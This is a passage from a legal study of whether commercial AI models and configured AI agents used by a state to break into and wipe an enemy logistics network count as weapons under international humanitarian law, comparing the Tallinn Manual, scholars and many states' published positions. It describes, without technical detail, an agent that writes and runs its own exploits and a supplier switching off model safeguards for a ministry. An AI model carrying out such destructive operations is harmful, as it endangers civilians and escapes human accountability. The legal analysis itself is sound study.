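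Rule 103 does not specify whose intention matters for the third test. If the supplier's did, a ban on military use in the terms of service would be enough to keep a tool that a state uses as a weapon from being classified as one. The 2013 commentary suggests that the state's intention matters, since it applies these rules to whatever a state develops or procures for its own forces and assesses a tool by the use the state expects. An operator who uses an approved agent to attack a hospital without orders has misused it, which is a matter for the law of targeting and the criminal courts.

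Intention should be judged by what officials asked for and what they had reason to expect, not by the model's own "intention". An agent pursuing a goal may choose a destructive route that nobody mentioned to it. If the agent's "intention" were what counted, the ministry could disown the result by keeping its instructions vague. Rule 92 supports looking at the officials instead, because it depends on reasonable expectation. A ministry that sends an agent to copy files, knowing from tests that it tends to ruin the servers it copies from, is planning an attack whether or not officials want the damage.

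| Thing | Used for the attack? | Designed for it? | Intended for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Literally yes, but outside the ministry's control unless it downloads them | No, if the training was general | Only as a component of the agent |
| Hosted service | The ministry's own sessions are; the whole service is not under its control | No | Only as a component of the agent |
| Configured agent | Yes, once it runs | Yes, by the ministry | Yes |
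| Exploit | Yes, once it runs | Yes, at least the part that does the damage | Yes, from the moment the agent writes it for the operation |

Under the Tallinn Manual's definitions, the agent and the exploit are means of warfare. The hosted service is a component that the reviewers have to understand, and the weights are not a separate means of warfare as long as the supplier keeps them.

### Primary purpose, offensive capability and effects

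Brown and Metcalf propose judging a capability by its primary purpose in context. This test easily excludes the weights and the hosted service. It includes an agent whose main purpose is to wreck the logistics network, but probably not one that the ministry wants mainly for spying and also plans to use against the network if war goes badly. Under the Tallinn definition, the second agent is also a means, because the ministry intends both uses. An exploit that only provides access would also be doubtful under Brown and Metcalf's test, because damage is not its main purpose.

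The result depends heavily on how broadly a lawyer defines the context. If the ministry uses nine-tenths of its subscription to summarise contracts, the subscription's primary purpose is clerical, even though the primary purpose of one agent with one target list may be destruction. A ministry that wanted to avoid a review would describe the subscription as a whole, so the test gives sensible results only if the lawyer applies it to the configured agent.

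The lawyer Justin McClelland, writing about Article 36 in 2003, defined means of warfare much more broadly. Buchan quotes him as including equipment that is not a weapon but has a "direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". The equipment need not damage anything, so an agent that only maps the logistics network to help aircraft bomb the right depot would qualify.

Buchan relies on this definition when he counts AI that informs targeting as a means of warfare. His examples are two Israeli systems, Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. He excludes AI that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate. Klaudia Klonowska, whose work he cites, suggests that AI targeting aids may be means of warfare, but concludes that the important point is that they are at least methods, so they need a review anyway.

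Under this definition, a general model could become part of a means of warfare without hacking anything. If intelligence officers use it to read intercepted messages and list depots worth bombing, this use affects offensive capability about as directly as Gospel does. Counting it seems right, since mistakes in the list could kill people. But "direct impact" is a loose standard and, read carelessly, could cover a word processor used to type orders. McClelland also refers to the force that the equipment belongs to. A hosted service doesn't fit that wording easily, although the ministry's own configuration belongs to the force on any reading.

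In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, Boothby (2013) focuses on the effects on the enemy. He counts as a cyber weapon any computer equipment or device designed, intended or used to have violent consequences, and he traces those consequences through several "orders of effect". In the logistics case, the first-order effect is on data in the enemy's computer. The second-order effect is that the network stops scheduling convoys. The third-order effect is that the units depending on this service run out of fuel, which may be the purpose of the operation. He treats the tool as applied to everything and everyone along this chain.

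Boothby, who helped edit the Tallinn Manual, reaches conclusions close to the Manual's. He treats data as an object only when the targeted system needs it to operate. He finds damage if the enemy has to make repairs before the system can work again. A temporary shutdown that merely irritates people is not damage, and a tool used only to cause one is not a weapon. His approach helps with general models because it separates what a tool could do from whether it is a weapon. Many computers could produce these effects, but they become weapons only through design, use or intention.

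### The argument that code is never a means of warfare

Jeffrey Biller, then a US Air Force lawyer, and Michael Schmitt, who directed both editions of the Tallinn Manual, reject this whole approach. They concede that most scholars disagree with them. If they are right, neither the agent nor any exploit it writes can be a weapon or a means of warfare, however much destruction follows.

Biller and Schmitt begin with things that everyone accepts as weapons and ask how each does its damage. Clubs, bullets and explosives transfer kinetic energy, a Taser sends a current through the body, and other weapons rely on heat, radiation, poison or disease. They then look for what these weapons have in common. They rule out the transfer of energy, because biological weapons and some chemical ones do not work that way. They also rule out immediate or visible harm, because radiation may take years to cause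 a cancer.

Two features remain. A means of warfare injures or kills people, or damages or destroys objects. It also delivers the "terminal effect", meaning that the weapon itself causes the harm, with no further device or action in between.

Biller and Schmitt argue that code lacks the second feature because it only gives instructions, which the target system interprets and carries out. Their main example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. Stuxnet sent instructions to the plant's control system, which then spun the centrifuges too fast. Similarly, when an attacker deletes files, the enemy's computer does the deleting. Biller and Schmitt therefore think the long debate over whether data is an "object" is irrelevant here.

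The law can still apply to a cyber operation that involves no weapon. An operation that harms or interferes with the enemy can be a method of warfare, and a method need not involve a weapon. Starving civilians, for example, is a banned method that needs none. If a cyber operation amounts to an attack, all the rules of targeting apply.

In the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 22*, a worked example for legal advisers, a state that has not joined Additional Protocol I uses a botnet to flood its enemy's emergency services, permanently damaging about a third of the computers. Under the Tallinn definitions, the botnet is a means of warfare and the flooding is a method. Under what the Toolkit calls the "novel approach", both are part of a single method. The state could then argue that it owed no formal review, because it is doubtful that customary international law requires one for methods.

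### Testing the argument

Biller and Schmitt give the example of a mobile phone that sets off a roadside bomb. The phone communicates with the bomb, but the bomb's blast kills people, so the bomb is a means of warfare and the phone is not. By analogy, an exploit is not a means of warfare either.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an exploit resembles a purpose-built detonator more than it resembles the phone. The phone fails their test for two reasons: it does not deliver the blast, and nobody designed it as part of a weapon. A purpose-built detonator does not deliver the blast either, but it would belong to the weapon system under their definition, which includes equipment with a function integral to a weapon's operation. Like the detonator, an exploit is made for the job, whether by someone or something. The main difference is that the detonator sets off a bomb that the attacker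 brought, while the exploit acts on a server that the enemy owns and that was harmless until the code reached it. It would be odd to say that an attacker who brought a bomb used a means of warfare but one who made a harmless machine cause a fire did not.

Biller and Schmitt accept that oddity. They imagine a saboteur who walks into a factory and turns off the cooling by hand so that the machinery overheats. He clearly used no weapon, they write, so a remote operation with the same result need not involve one. This is their best point, because it shows that violent consequences alone do not prove there was a weapon. But the saboteur brought no tool. If he had carried a device built to defeat the plant's safety controls, most people would hesitate to say he had no weapon.

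They also write that no other type of weapon requires an intervening step by the target, but a landmine doesn't explode until the victim steps on it. They could answer that the mine itself supplies the explosion once triggered. But that answer would bring back a test based on the source of the destructive energy, which they rejected because of biological weapons.

Biological weapons are harder for Biller and Schmitt to distinguish from malicious code. They argue that a biological virus differs because the body need not take any action for the virus to harm it. But a virus cannot reproduce by itself. It carries genetic instructions into a cell, and the cell's own machinery copies them, which closely resembles their description of a computer executing malicious code.

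Their comparison with human speech has a similar weakness. An air traffic controller who lies to a pilot about the plane's altitude may cause a crash, and nobody would call the lie a weapon. But the pilot can doubt what he hears and check it before acting, whereas a server runs a working exploit automatically. This difference is relevant because a human decision between an act and its result often matters in law, and a processor executing an instruction is more like a trigger releasing a firing pin.

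Boothby had answered the point about indirectness six years earlier. Biller and Schmitt quote his description of means as equipment "used directly to deliver force", but in the same article he accepts that cyber activity is inherently indirect and still counts the tool as a weapon. Lisa Cohen also replies to the point in Völkerrechtsblog's *Is ‘Cyberwar’ Fought with Weapons?* (2021). She argues that no authoritative definition of a weapon requires the damage to be its first effect, and that a rule drawn from physical weapons will naturally exclude things that work differently. She adds that if loss of function counts as damage, the first effect of ransomware is also the terminal one, because it encrypts files to make them unusable.

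Overall, the replies are stronger than the argument, but a legitimate practical worry remains, because nobody could formally review every piece of code that operators write during an operation. Under Biller and Schmitt's approach, a party to the Protocol reviews only categories of technique.

A review of the technique alone would leave out too much for an AI agent. "Let an agent find its own way into a network and disable it" is one technique, and a lawyer might approve it once for every model. But one model may succeed where another always fails, as the Zero Energy results showed, and a third might succeed but damage neighbouring systems on the way. Reviewers have to examine the particular agent to detect these differences, and the Tallinn definition gives them a reason to do so.

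### Off-the-shelf products

Biller and Schmitt also argue that equipment belongs to a weapon system only if someone built it to employ or directly support a weapon. This claim matters more for general models than their claims about code, and a lawyer could accept it while rejecting all of those. On their view, an ordinary truck with a rocket launcher on the back is not a weapon system, because nobody designed the truck for such attacks. Likewise, off-the-shelf computers and network equipment do not become means of warfare when an attacker uses them. Purpose-built equipment could qualify, but only if what it sends to the target is itself a weapon, and they argue that code never is.

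This claim fits the supplier's side of the example well. The weights and the hosted service are civilian products that law firms and hospitals use for the same work as the ministry. It would be strange if an accountant's software became a weapon because a foreign army had opened an account with the same company. The claim also means that a customer going to war does not place a weapon on the territory of the supplier's home state.

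The comparison to a launcher mounted on a truck is less convincing for the agent. Reviewers can unbolt the launcher, test it on a range and approve it for any vehicle strong enough to carry it. They can't test an agent's configuration separately in this way, because its instructions and tools do nothing without the model, and the agent's behavior on the enemy's network comes largely from the model. If they reviewed only the configuration, they would miss much of what determines that behavior. The model may remain a civilian product and still need testing as part of the agent.

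A model is also no longer "off-the-shelf" once a supplier retrains it at a ministry's request to break into enemy networks, because the retrained model is purpose-built even if most of its weights are unchanged.

| Definition | Weights | Hosted service | Configured agent | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn Manual | Not while the supplier holds them | Only as a component | Means, if the planned operation is an attack | Means, on the same condition |
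| Primary purpose | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Weapon if its main job is destruction | Weapon if it does the damage; doubtful if it only gives access |
| Direct impact on offensive capability | Not by themselves | Doubtful | Means, even if it only finds targets for others | Means |
| Terminal effect | Never a means | Never a means | Never a means; using it may be a method | Never a means; using it may be a method |

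### Autonomy and the label

Much public argument about military AI assumes that software becomes a weapon when it starts to act by itself. Among legal definitions, Cohen's comes closest to this view. She would call a cyber capability a means of warfare if it is automated, can start the process that leads to harm without human interference, and is both able and intended by its user to cause more than inconvenience. A tool that only gives a person control of a system, which the person must then misuse by hand, would be a method of warfare.

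Under Cohen's test, an unattended logistics agent is a means of warfare. If the ministry requires an officer to approve the final command, the agent becomes a method, even though its code and servers are unchanged. For a state outside the Protocol, this reclassification might remove the need for a formal review. The officer's approval may well make the operation safer, but it is a poor reason to stop examining the tool.

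The other definitions do not depend on autonomy. A rifle is a weapon without having any, and Boothby is willing to call malicious code on a memory stick a weapon even if it does nothing until someone presses "enter". Biller and Schmitt classify Stuxnet, which followed instructions written in advance, the same way as the 2015 operation against Ukraine's power grid, in which intruders took control in real time. An agent that spends the night repairing flaws in the ministry's own servers may be highly autonomous, but no definition makes it a weapon.

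Autonomy matters in judging whether an agent is lawful, because reviewers find it harder to predict what an unsupervised agent will do. It also affects which familiar thing the agent most resembles, and lawyers tend to reason by analogy when the definitions don't settle a question.

The ministry's agent might count as a weapon system. Buchan regards all of Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, as a single weapon system because the chain from identifying a target to engaging it is unbroken. Iron Dome detects an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land, decides whether to intercept it and guides the interceptor. The agent has a similar chain, in which it explores the network, picks the servers that matter, writes an exploit and runs it. The main difference is that engineers designed and tested Iron Dome's interceptors beforehand, while the agent writes its exploits during the operation.

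Some lawyers may prefer to compare the model to a workshop. A lathe that turns rifle barrels is industrial machinery, and armies do not review it as a weapon. The comparison works well if the ministry asks a hosted model to write an exploit and its own specialists then test the code, decide where to use it and run it. In that case the exploit needs a review but the service that produced it does not, although the service's record of errors is useful evidence. The comparison fails if the model also runs the exploits it writes.

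The third possibility is to see the agent as an operator, but legally it has to count as equipment. The agent does the work of a human hacker, in roughly the same order and often with the same tools, and nobody conducts an Article 36 review of a hacker. Biller and Schmitt's saboteur could lend some support to this view, because an agent in his place would be misusing the enemy's machinery just as he did. But the law can leave people out of weapons reviews because it controls them in other ways. They have legal duties, their commanders can order them to stop, and courts can punish them. An agent owes no duties under Article 57 and cannot stand trial. If the ministry treated it as a member of staff, it would escape weapons review without being accountable as a person would be.

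A model that chooses targets and acts on its choice is therefore closest to a weapon system, provided that the ministry expects it to cause the kind of harm that makes an operation an attack. A model that writes exploits for people to use is closer to a workshop that makes weapons. The difference may depend on a single permission. An agent that can only write and test code on an isolated machine has to hand its work to someone else. If an administrator connects it to the enemy's network and lets it run what it writes, it becomes a weapon system with no change to its weights.

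## Applying what states have said about cyber weapons

A German lawyer and an Israeli lawyer, each following their own government's published view, could disagree about whether the same plan for the logistics agent describes an attack, and therefore about whether the agent is a weapon. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) count 36 states that had issued positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025. Of these, 24 mention the notion of attack. Biggio and Kastelic judge that 12 read it broadly, six read it narrowly and six leave the question open.

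### Five views of an attack

Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, sets out five possible views, from narrowest to widest, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). Suppose the ministry's agent wipes the enemy's convoy schedules but damages no equipment.

| Test | When a cyber operation is an attack | Result for the wiped schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Violence in itself | Never, because the operation itself involves no violence | Not an attack |
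| Physical harm | When one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy physical objects | Not an attack, unless the missing schedules would foreseeably lead to such harm |
| Replaced parts | When the loss of function is so serious that the enemy must replace physical components | Not an attack, if the same machines will work again once the data is back |
| Lost function | When it disables the target system, even without physical damage | An attack, if the network can no longer schedule convoys |
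| Corrupted data | Possibly whenever it corrupts or destroys data, even if the system keeps working | Probably an attack, even if a backup keeps the convoys moving |

No state publicly holds that a cyber operation can never be an attack. Liivoja thinks some governments that refuse to discuss how IHL applies to cyber operations may privately hold this view.

Israel and Denmark apply the physical-harm test. Israel said in 2020 that "mere loss or impairment of functionality to infrastructure would be insufficient", according to the Cyber Law Toolkit, which reproduces most of the statements discussed here. It argued that electronic warfare, psychological warfare and economic sanctions had never been treated as attacks, and it saw no special rule for computers. Both governments do count indirect physical harm. Israel's example is a power cut at a military airfield that is expected to bring down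 an aircraft, and Denmark's is the loss of a military air traffic control system. If the wiped files told depot crews which ammunition to keep cool, and the ministry expected a fire, both governments would probably call the wipe an attack, but idle lorries alone would not be enough.

Ukraine's defence ministry has chosen the replaced-parts test in an internal Green Paper, a guide for its forces. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the ministry's international law division, describes the paper in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026). She presents the test as a middle position between the Tallinn majority, which in her account required physical damage, and a broader reading. But as Liivoja points out, most of the Tallinn experts counted the need for new components as damage, so Ukraine's position is close to theirs.

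Zavorotko applies the test to the December 2023 cyber operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million subscribers lost service for two days, and bank terminals and air-raid alert relays stopped working. She concludes that the operation can plausibly be treated as an attack, but the effects she lists are lost services and lost money, not replaced equipment. If Kyivstar did not have to replace any equipment, the ministry is interpreting its own test broadly. Wiping the schedules would not be an attack under the Green Paper's wording.

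France comes closest to describing the ministry's operation. In a 2019 paper, it said that deleting data is an attack if it disables a service essential to the enemy's military capabilities. A temporary effect counts only if the enemy has to act to restore the system, for example by reinstalling a network. Wiping the schedules would therefore be an attack if technicians had to rebuild the database, but probably not if the network restored itself from a copy within minutes. France does not consider flooding a propaganda website with traffic an attack, and compares it to jamming a radio station.

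Austria also accepts loss of function as enough for an attack, but its 2024 paper refers to operations "designed to disable" an adversary's network, which points to the operation's purpose. An Austrian lawyer could therefore call the wipe an attack even if the enemy's backup worked, while a French lawyer might not. Japan is more cautious, and said in 2021 that operations which may destroy or neutralise military targets "may also constitute" attacks, depending on the circumstances. A wipe that leaves an army unable to schedule its convoys arguably neutralises its logistics network.

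Germany's 2021 paper *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* gives the broadest definition of an attack. It includes harmful effects on information that a system stores, processes or transmits, even without physical damage. Under this definition, deleting the convoy schedules is an attack even if no convoy is delayed. Germany excludes mere intrusion and the copying of data, so copying the schedules is not an attack.

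Several other governments may reach the same conclusion as Germany because they treat data as an "object". If data is an object, destroying it is damage, and an operation that causes damage is an attack even under the physical-harm test. Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 states with a published position on whether data is an object. Seven say it is, including Austria, Costa Rica, France and Germany. Denmark and Israel disagree because they understand objects as visible and tangible, and two states think the question needs more study.

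### States that compare cyber operations with bombs

Britain, Australia, the Czech Republic and New Zealand compare a cyber operation with an ordinary armed attack. Britain said in 2021 that a cyber operation can be an attack if it has "the same or similar effects to kinetic action" that would be an attack. Biggio and Kastelic place all four governments among those that interpret "attack" narrowly, though they say some of these classifications are indirect.

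The comparison can be read in two ways, because a bomb on the enemy's server room would both wreck the machines and stop the convoys. Wiping the schedules may be nearly identical to the bombing if the relevant effect is stopping the convoys, but it is not similar if the relevant effect is wrecking the machines. The British sentence does not specify which effect counts, so the ministry's lawyers would be rash to assume that Britain regards the wipe as less than an attack.

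The people who classify these statements disagree about New Zealand's. Its definition covers "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". The Cyber Law Toolkit lists New Zealand among the states that do not require physical damage, while Biggio and Kastelic take the same words to mean permanent and irreversible loss of function. New Zealand's foreign ministry revised the country's position in *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) but kept this definition word for word. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, since "including" makes lost function a kind of physical damage. On that reading, the result depends on whether the schedules can be restored from backups. If the agent also destroys every copy, the loss starts to resemble what a bomb would do.

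Canada said in 2022 that a cyber operation could count as an attack if it does more than trivial harm to computer infrastructure or the systems that rely on it. Halting an army's supply convoys would surely meet that test. Italy counts more than minimal disruption of critical infrastructure, so its answer would depend on whether a military logistics network is critical infrastructure. Switzerland commits only to the view that physical harm counts, and says that protecting data when there is no such harm remains a challenge.

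The United States has not adopted any of the five tests. In 2016 it listed factors to weigh, including whether an operation's effects are kinetic, the nature and scope of those effects, and the operation's connection with the conflict. It added that even an operation that is not an attack must be "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war" if it seizes or destroys enemy property. If an American lawyer regarded the schedules as property, the ministry's plan would need that justification, which would rarely be hard to show for the supply lines of an army in the field.

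### Civilian records on the same servers

Suppose the enemy's logistics command rents space from a commercial data centre, and the agent cannot delete the schedules without deleting the booking records of civilian haulage firms. Biggio and Kastelic work through a similar case, in which an armed force uses data-wiping malware against two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding civilian social security records.

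On the narrow view of both "attack" and "data", the ministry's operation is not an attack, and the rule of proportionality does not apply to the lost bookings. The commander still has a duty of constant care to spare civilians, and medical services and other specially protected categories may remain off limits. On the wide view, the bookings are civilian objects. The ministry must count their loss as civilian damage and cancel the operation if that damage would be excessive. If the agent deletes everything it finds without distinguishing military files from civilian ones, the attack is indiscriminate.

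Ireland gave the main argument for the wide view in 2023. Under the narrow view, a belligerent could disable a civilian electricity, banking or communications network and claim that essential rules protecting civilians did not apply. The argument is persuasive because the narrow view would protect a bank's physical property better than its customers' accounts. Israel answers that the treaty uses the word "violence", and that armies have always disrupted things without attacking them. That is a reasonable account of the term's history, but electronic jamming usually ends when the transmitter is switched off, while deleted records may be lost permanently.

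The wide view is not always more restrictive for a force. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Biggio and Kastelic conclude that a state which treats data as an object may have to attack the data instead of the building. For the ministry, this could mean using the agent instead of an air strike on the data centre, if it trusts the agent to stay within the right files.

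### From attack to weapon

Buchan explains that most lawyers define a weapon as an instrument for conducting attacks, so a state whose definition of attack includes virtual harm must also treat software that causes such harm as a weapon, and review it. Under Germany's definition, an agent built only to wipe schedules is therefore a weapon. Under Denmark's it probably is not, although Denmark is a party to the Protocol and may still have to review the agent's use as a method of warfare.

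Austria's 2024 paper uses the Tallinn wording on means of warfare but takes a broader view of what counts as an attack than most Tallinn experts do, so the same wording covers more tools. According to the CCDCOE, Austria also wants reviewers to consider the particular computer environment in which they expect their forces to use a cyber weapon, because such weapons are less standardised than physical ones. Reviewing only the hosted service, without considering a target network, would not be enough under this approach.

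Other governments have been less specific. Australia says that a cyber capability "could, in certain circumstances" be a weapon, means or method that needs review. According to the CCDCOE, Canada says that the duty applies to cyber capabilities but that "not all" of them are weapons, means or methods. Both governments therefore accept that software can need review, but neither says how to tell which software does. A general model that a ministry uses to summarise contracts is an obvious candidate for exclusion under Canada's position.

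Costa Rica's example is "ransomware or other forms of malware" designed for armed conflict or expected to be used in one. The exploit fits this description well, and so does the configured agent if a program's instructions can make it malware. A hosted service with millions of civilian customers does not fit. Costa Rica also says, in a passage quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *International humanitarian law (jus in bello)*, that IHL prohibits developing "new weapons or other military cyber capabilities" inconsistent with it. "Other military cyber capabilities" covers more than weapons, but the word "military" still excludes a product that a company trains for the public.

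Germany observes that armed forces usually tailor cyber tools to their targets, because an exploit depends on a vulnerability in a particular system. They therefore often develop the tool while planning the operation, and the weapons review overlaps with the precautions that planners must take. This account fits the agent's exploits but fits the model poorly, because the supplier trained the model before anyone had chosen a target and the ministry can use it against other networks. Germany's reasoning supports examining the exploit with the operation, but gives no reason to delay examining the model until then.

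Germany also distinguishes between malware that spreads widely and malware that causes widespread damage. It considers a virus unlawful if it is designed to spread its harmful effects uncontrollably, but accepts a program that passes through many civilian systems and damages only one military target. On this view, an AI agent that crosses a haulage firm's network to reach the enemy's servers would not be indiscriminate for that reason alone, if it left the firm's computers working.

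France and Germany both stress configuration. France argues that forces can configure a cyber weapon for the effects they want, which helps them avoid excessive civilian damage. Germany suggests a setting that limits a tool's effects or a mechanism that turns it off. The ministry's own staff choose most of those settings when they build the agent, so it makes more sense to review the agent than the weights.

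Switzerland lists four features that make a means or method of warfare unlawful in itself. Three are the familiar grounds of unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects and a specific ban. The fourth is widespread, long-term or severe damage to the natural environment that the users intend or may expect. Although these criteria are for judging whether a weapon is lawful, they are also a useful check on whether something is a weapon at all. Reviewers can ask whether an agent with a given set of tools will stay on its target, but they cannot sensibly ask this about a file of weights, which has no target until somebody supplies one.

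### The model as a component

The hosted service raises a problem that armies have already faced with sensors and radars. Buchan quotes a 2017 working paper in which the Netherlands and Switzerland discuss a targeting sensor that a state buys as part of a missile system. The sensor itself harms nobody, but the two governments say that reviewers need to consider it when they review the missile. The model has a similar but more important role in the agent, because it chooses the route as well as the target. By this reasoning, Dutch and Swiss reviewers would probably examine the model without calling the supplier's whole service a weapon.

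The US Army's 1979 definition of a weapon system gives that approach less support. It covers the weapon and the components it needs, but only those "having a direct injuring or damaging effect". A sensor would normally fall outside this definition. The hosted model might also fall outside it if the exploit does the damage, but not if the model itself sends the command that deletes the files.

### Three American definitions

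Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2012 speech that states should review weapons, "including those that employ a cyber capability". Section 16.6 of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual uses very similar wording and says that reviewers would probably ask whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. Buchan, who still relied on the manual in 2026, bases his narrow reading of American review policy on section 6.2, which refers only to weapons and weapon systems. Both the speech and the manual require that there first be a weapon, and treat the cyber capability as something it uses.

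The US Air Force defines "cyber capability" as a category that applies whether or not something is a weapon. Its Instruction 51-401, from August 2018, covers any device, program or script, or any combination of software and hardware, "intended to deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate" an adversary's information, information systems or networks. The definition does not require damage, so an agent that only delays the enemy's messages for an hour would qualify.

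The two approaches agree about an agent that a commander sends to ruin the logistics servers, but they can differ over milder operations. An Air Force lawyer could immediately classify the message-delaying agent as a cyber capability, while a lawyer relying only on the manual would still have to argue about whether it was a weapon. The 1979 Army regulation would help with that argument, since it defines weapons to include devices whose intended effect is "disabling" enemy materiel or property. Wiping the schedules arguably disables the servers for the only purpose the enemy has for them.

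The hosted service alone probably falls outside every American definition, because each depends on a hostile purpose and the supplier sells the service for civilian work. The Air Force's phrase about combinations of software could still cover the service as one part of the agent. The Air Force text dates from 2018 and the Army text from 1979, so an American lawyer should check for later editions before relying on either.

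### Britain, China and Russia

Britain has said more about attacks than about the tools used in them. But according to Buchan, its defence ministry stated in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review. That would cover a model subscription first used for office work and later for hacking, though the statement seems to assume that the system has already had a first review.

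According to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, China accepts in principle that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace but is reluctant to say precisely how existing law applies there. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, follows that pattern. It calls on every country not to sabotage another's critical infrastructure, including transport and the defence industry, but does not mention IHL, define an attack or discuss weapons reviews. A lawyer could use it to argue that China would condemn an operation against a logistics network, but could not determine from it whether China would classify the agent as a weapon.

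Russia's view is no easier to apply. In *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations*, Kozyulin (2026) describes the law as contested, only partly developed and lacking well-established criteria. He works at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, but he writes as a scholar, and his article does not commit the government.

### Likely results for the ministry's operation

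No state in the table has applied its statements to a general AI model, so the last two columns are entirely inferred. The inferences are based on the assumptions that the agent's only task is to wipe the schedules and that the supplier keeps control of the hosted service.

| State | Wording | Hosted service (inference) | Configured agent (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A cyber capability "could, in certain circumstances" need review | Probably no separate review | Probably reviewed, at least as a method |
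| Austria | Software "used, designed or intended to be used" for an attack | Examined as part of the agent | Means of warfare, because its purpose is to disable a network |
| Canada | "Not all" cyber capabilities are weapons, means or methods | Probably excluded | Probably a weapon or means |
| Costa Rica | "Ransomware or other forms of malware" meant for armed conflict | Outside the example | Means of warfare |
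| Denmark | Attacks have "effects akin to those of a kinetic attack" | No separate review | Not a weapon for this task; its use may be a method |
| France | Attack if systems "no longer provide the service" | Examined as part of the agent | Weapon, if the enemy has to act to restore the network |
| Germany | Attack includes harmful effects on stored information | Examined as part of the agent | Means of warfare, even if a backup works |
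| Israel | Attack requires "physical damage" or injury | No separate review | Not a weapon for this task |
| Japan | "Destruction or neutralization of military targets" may be an attack | Unclear | Probably a weapon |
| New Zealand | Lost function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack" | Unclear | Depends on whether the loss is lasting |
| Switzerland | Physical harm "at the very least" | Examined as a critical component | Reviewed at least as a method; weapon status open |
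| Ukraine | Lost function that requires new physical components | No separate review | Not a weapon for this task, on the Green Paper's wording |
| United Kingdom | "Same or similar effects to kinetic action" | Unclear | Weapon status unclear; reviewed at least as a method |
| United States, Law of War Manual | Policy covers "weapons or weapon systems" | Probably outside | Reviewed if it is a weapon, which is likely but arguable |
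| United States, Air Force | Intended to "deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate" | Covered only as part of a combination | Cyber capability |

The governments disagree much more about the agent than about the service. Even the government with the narrowest definition of a cyber weapon would probably change its answer if the ministry gave the agent one more task, such as making the fuel pumps overheat.

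### Silence on general models

No government appears to have said publicly, in 2025 or 2026, whether a general AI model is a weapon or a means of warfare. China's July 2026 paper comes closest. It proposes global standards for testing the risks of "AI large models", the usual Chinese term for such models, but treats them as a cybersecurity matter and does not classify them under the law of war.

This is partly because diplomats discuss military AI and cyber operations in different forums. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, the year the UN secretary-general published his first report on military AI. The law of cyber operations has its own UN forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. New Zealand addressed the two subjects one after the other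 in MFAT's *2025 UNGA First Committee Thematic Cluster statement* (2025). A commercial model that breaks into military networks falls under both subjects, so a delegation in one forum can easily leave it to the other.

States have made general statements that would cover such a model once an army adopts it. The Republic of Korea told the UN in 2025 that armed forces must develop, deploy and use AI capabilities responsibly throughout their life cycle and in accordance with IHL. According to a UN transcript, a speaker in another debate complained that commercial hardware, cloud services and software tools had been turned to military and intelligence use, which made oversight "exceptionally challenging". Both remarks concern what armed forces do with a product, and neither supports treating the product as a weapon while it is still on sale to everyone.

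### How much these statements count

A state's position paper is not a treaty and does not bind other states. Liivoja considers the legal significance of these statements unsettled, but says they at least help lawyers interpret Additional Protocol I and provide evidence of what states believe customary law requires.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the later practice of a treaty's parties carries most weight when it shows that they agree on what the treaty means. Twelve wide readings and six narrow ones do not show agreement, especially when most of the Protocol's more than 170 parties have published nothing. The statements are therefore only a supplementary aid to interpretation. Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, so their papers cannot help to establish such an agreement and count mainly towards customary international law.

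The other states' silence should not be read as consent. Experts quoted by the Council of Europe cautioned against assuming that a government's silence means acquiescence, though they noted that others may take it that way. A small foreign ministry may have no lawyer free to write a paper on cyber operations.

States' statements are often less specific than the ministry needs. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, found that those published by July 2025 mostly set out general positions without saying how the law applies to particular scenarios. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand's statement, issued that month, confirms that IHL covers cyberwarfare, but that does not place Thailand on Liivoja's scale. Any inference about a hosted model goes further than the governments have.

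A document's form also affects how well it shows a state's legal view. Koh spoke in public as his government's senior international lawyer, so his speech is good evidence of an official legal view, although he said only that states "should" conduct reviews. The Law of War Manual describes American reviews as policy. An Air Force instruction is addressed to the service's own members, so it is little evidence of what the United States thinks other countries must do. Ukraine's Green Paper is an internal guide, so it helps predict how Ukrainian officers will classify an operation but is weaker as a statement to other states.

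For the ministry's lawyers, their own government's paper will usually matter most. UNIDIR's *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024) recommends such papers as reference documents for a government's dealings with its partners. An enemy can consult them too. If Germany wiped a database and denied that this was an attack, its opponent could rebut the denial by quoting Germany's own definition of an attack.

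Allies who plan an operation together may also have to apply more than one definition of an attack. A German officer who helps direct a Danish AI agent cannot rely on Denmark's view that deleting data is not an attack. The simplest solution is to plan the operation under the broadest definition that any partner accepts, and to review the agent as a weapon from the start.

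## Carrying out the legal review of a model

Suppose the ministry accepts that its logistics agent needs a review, as a means of warfare or at least as a method. Buchan thinks the main steps are obvious. Reviewers look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the item. If they find none, they test it against the general rules on weapons. At both steps they consider the item's normal or expected use, so they must start by writing down what it is and how the ministry will use it.

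### Defining the item and its expected use

Because the review covers the configured agent and not only the commercial model, the file should record the model's name and version, the agent's instructions and tools, the passwords and network connections it starts with, and any safeguards that the supplier has switched off for the ministry.

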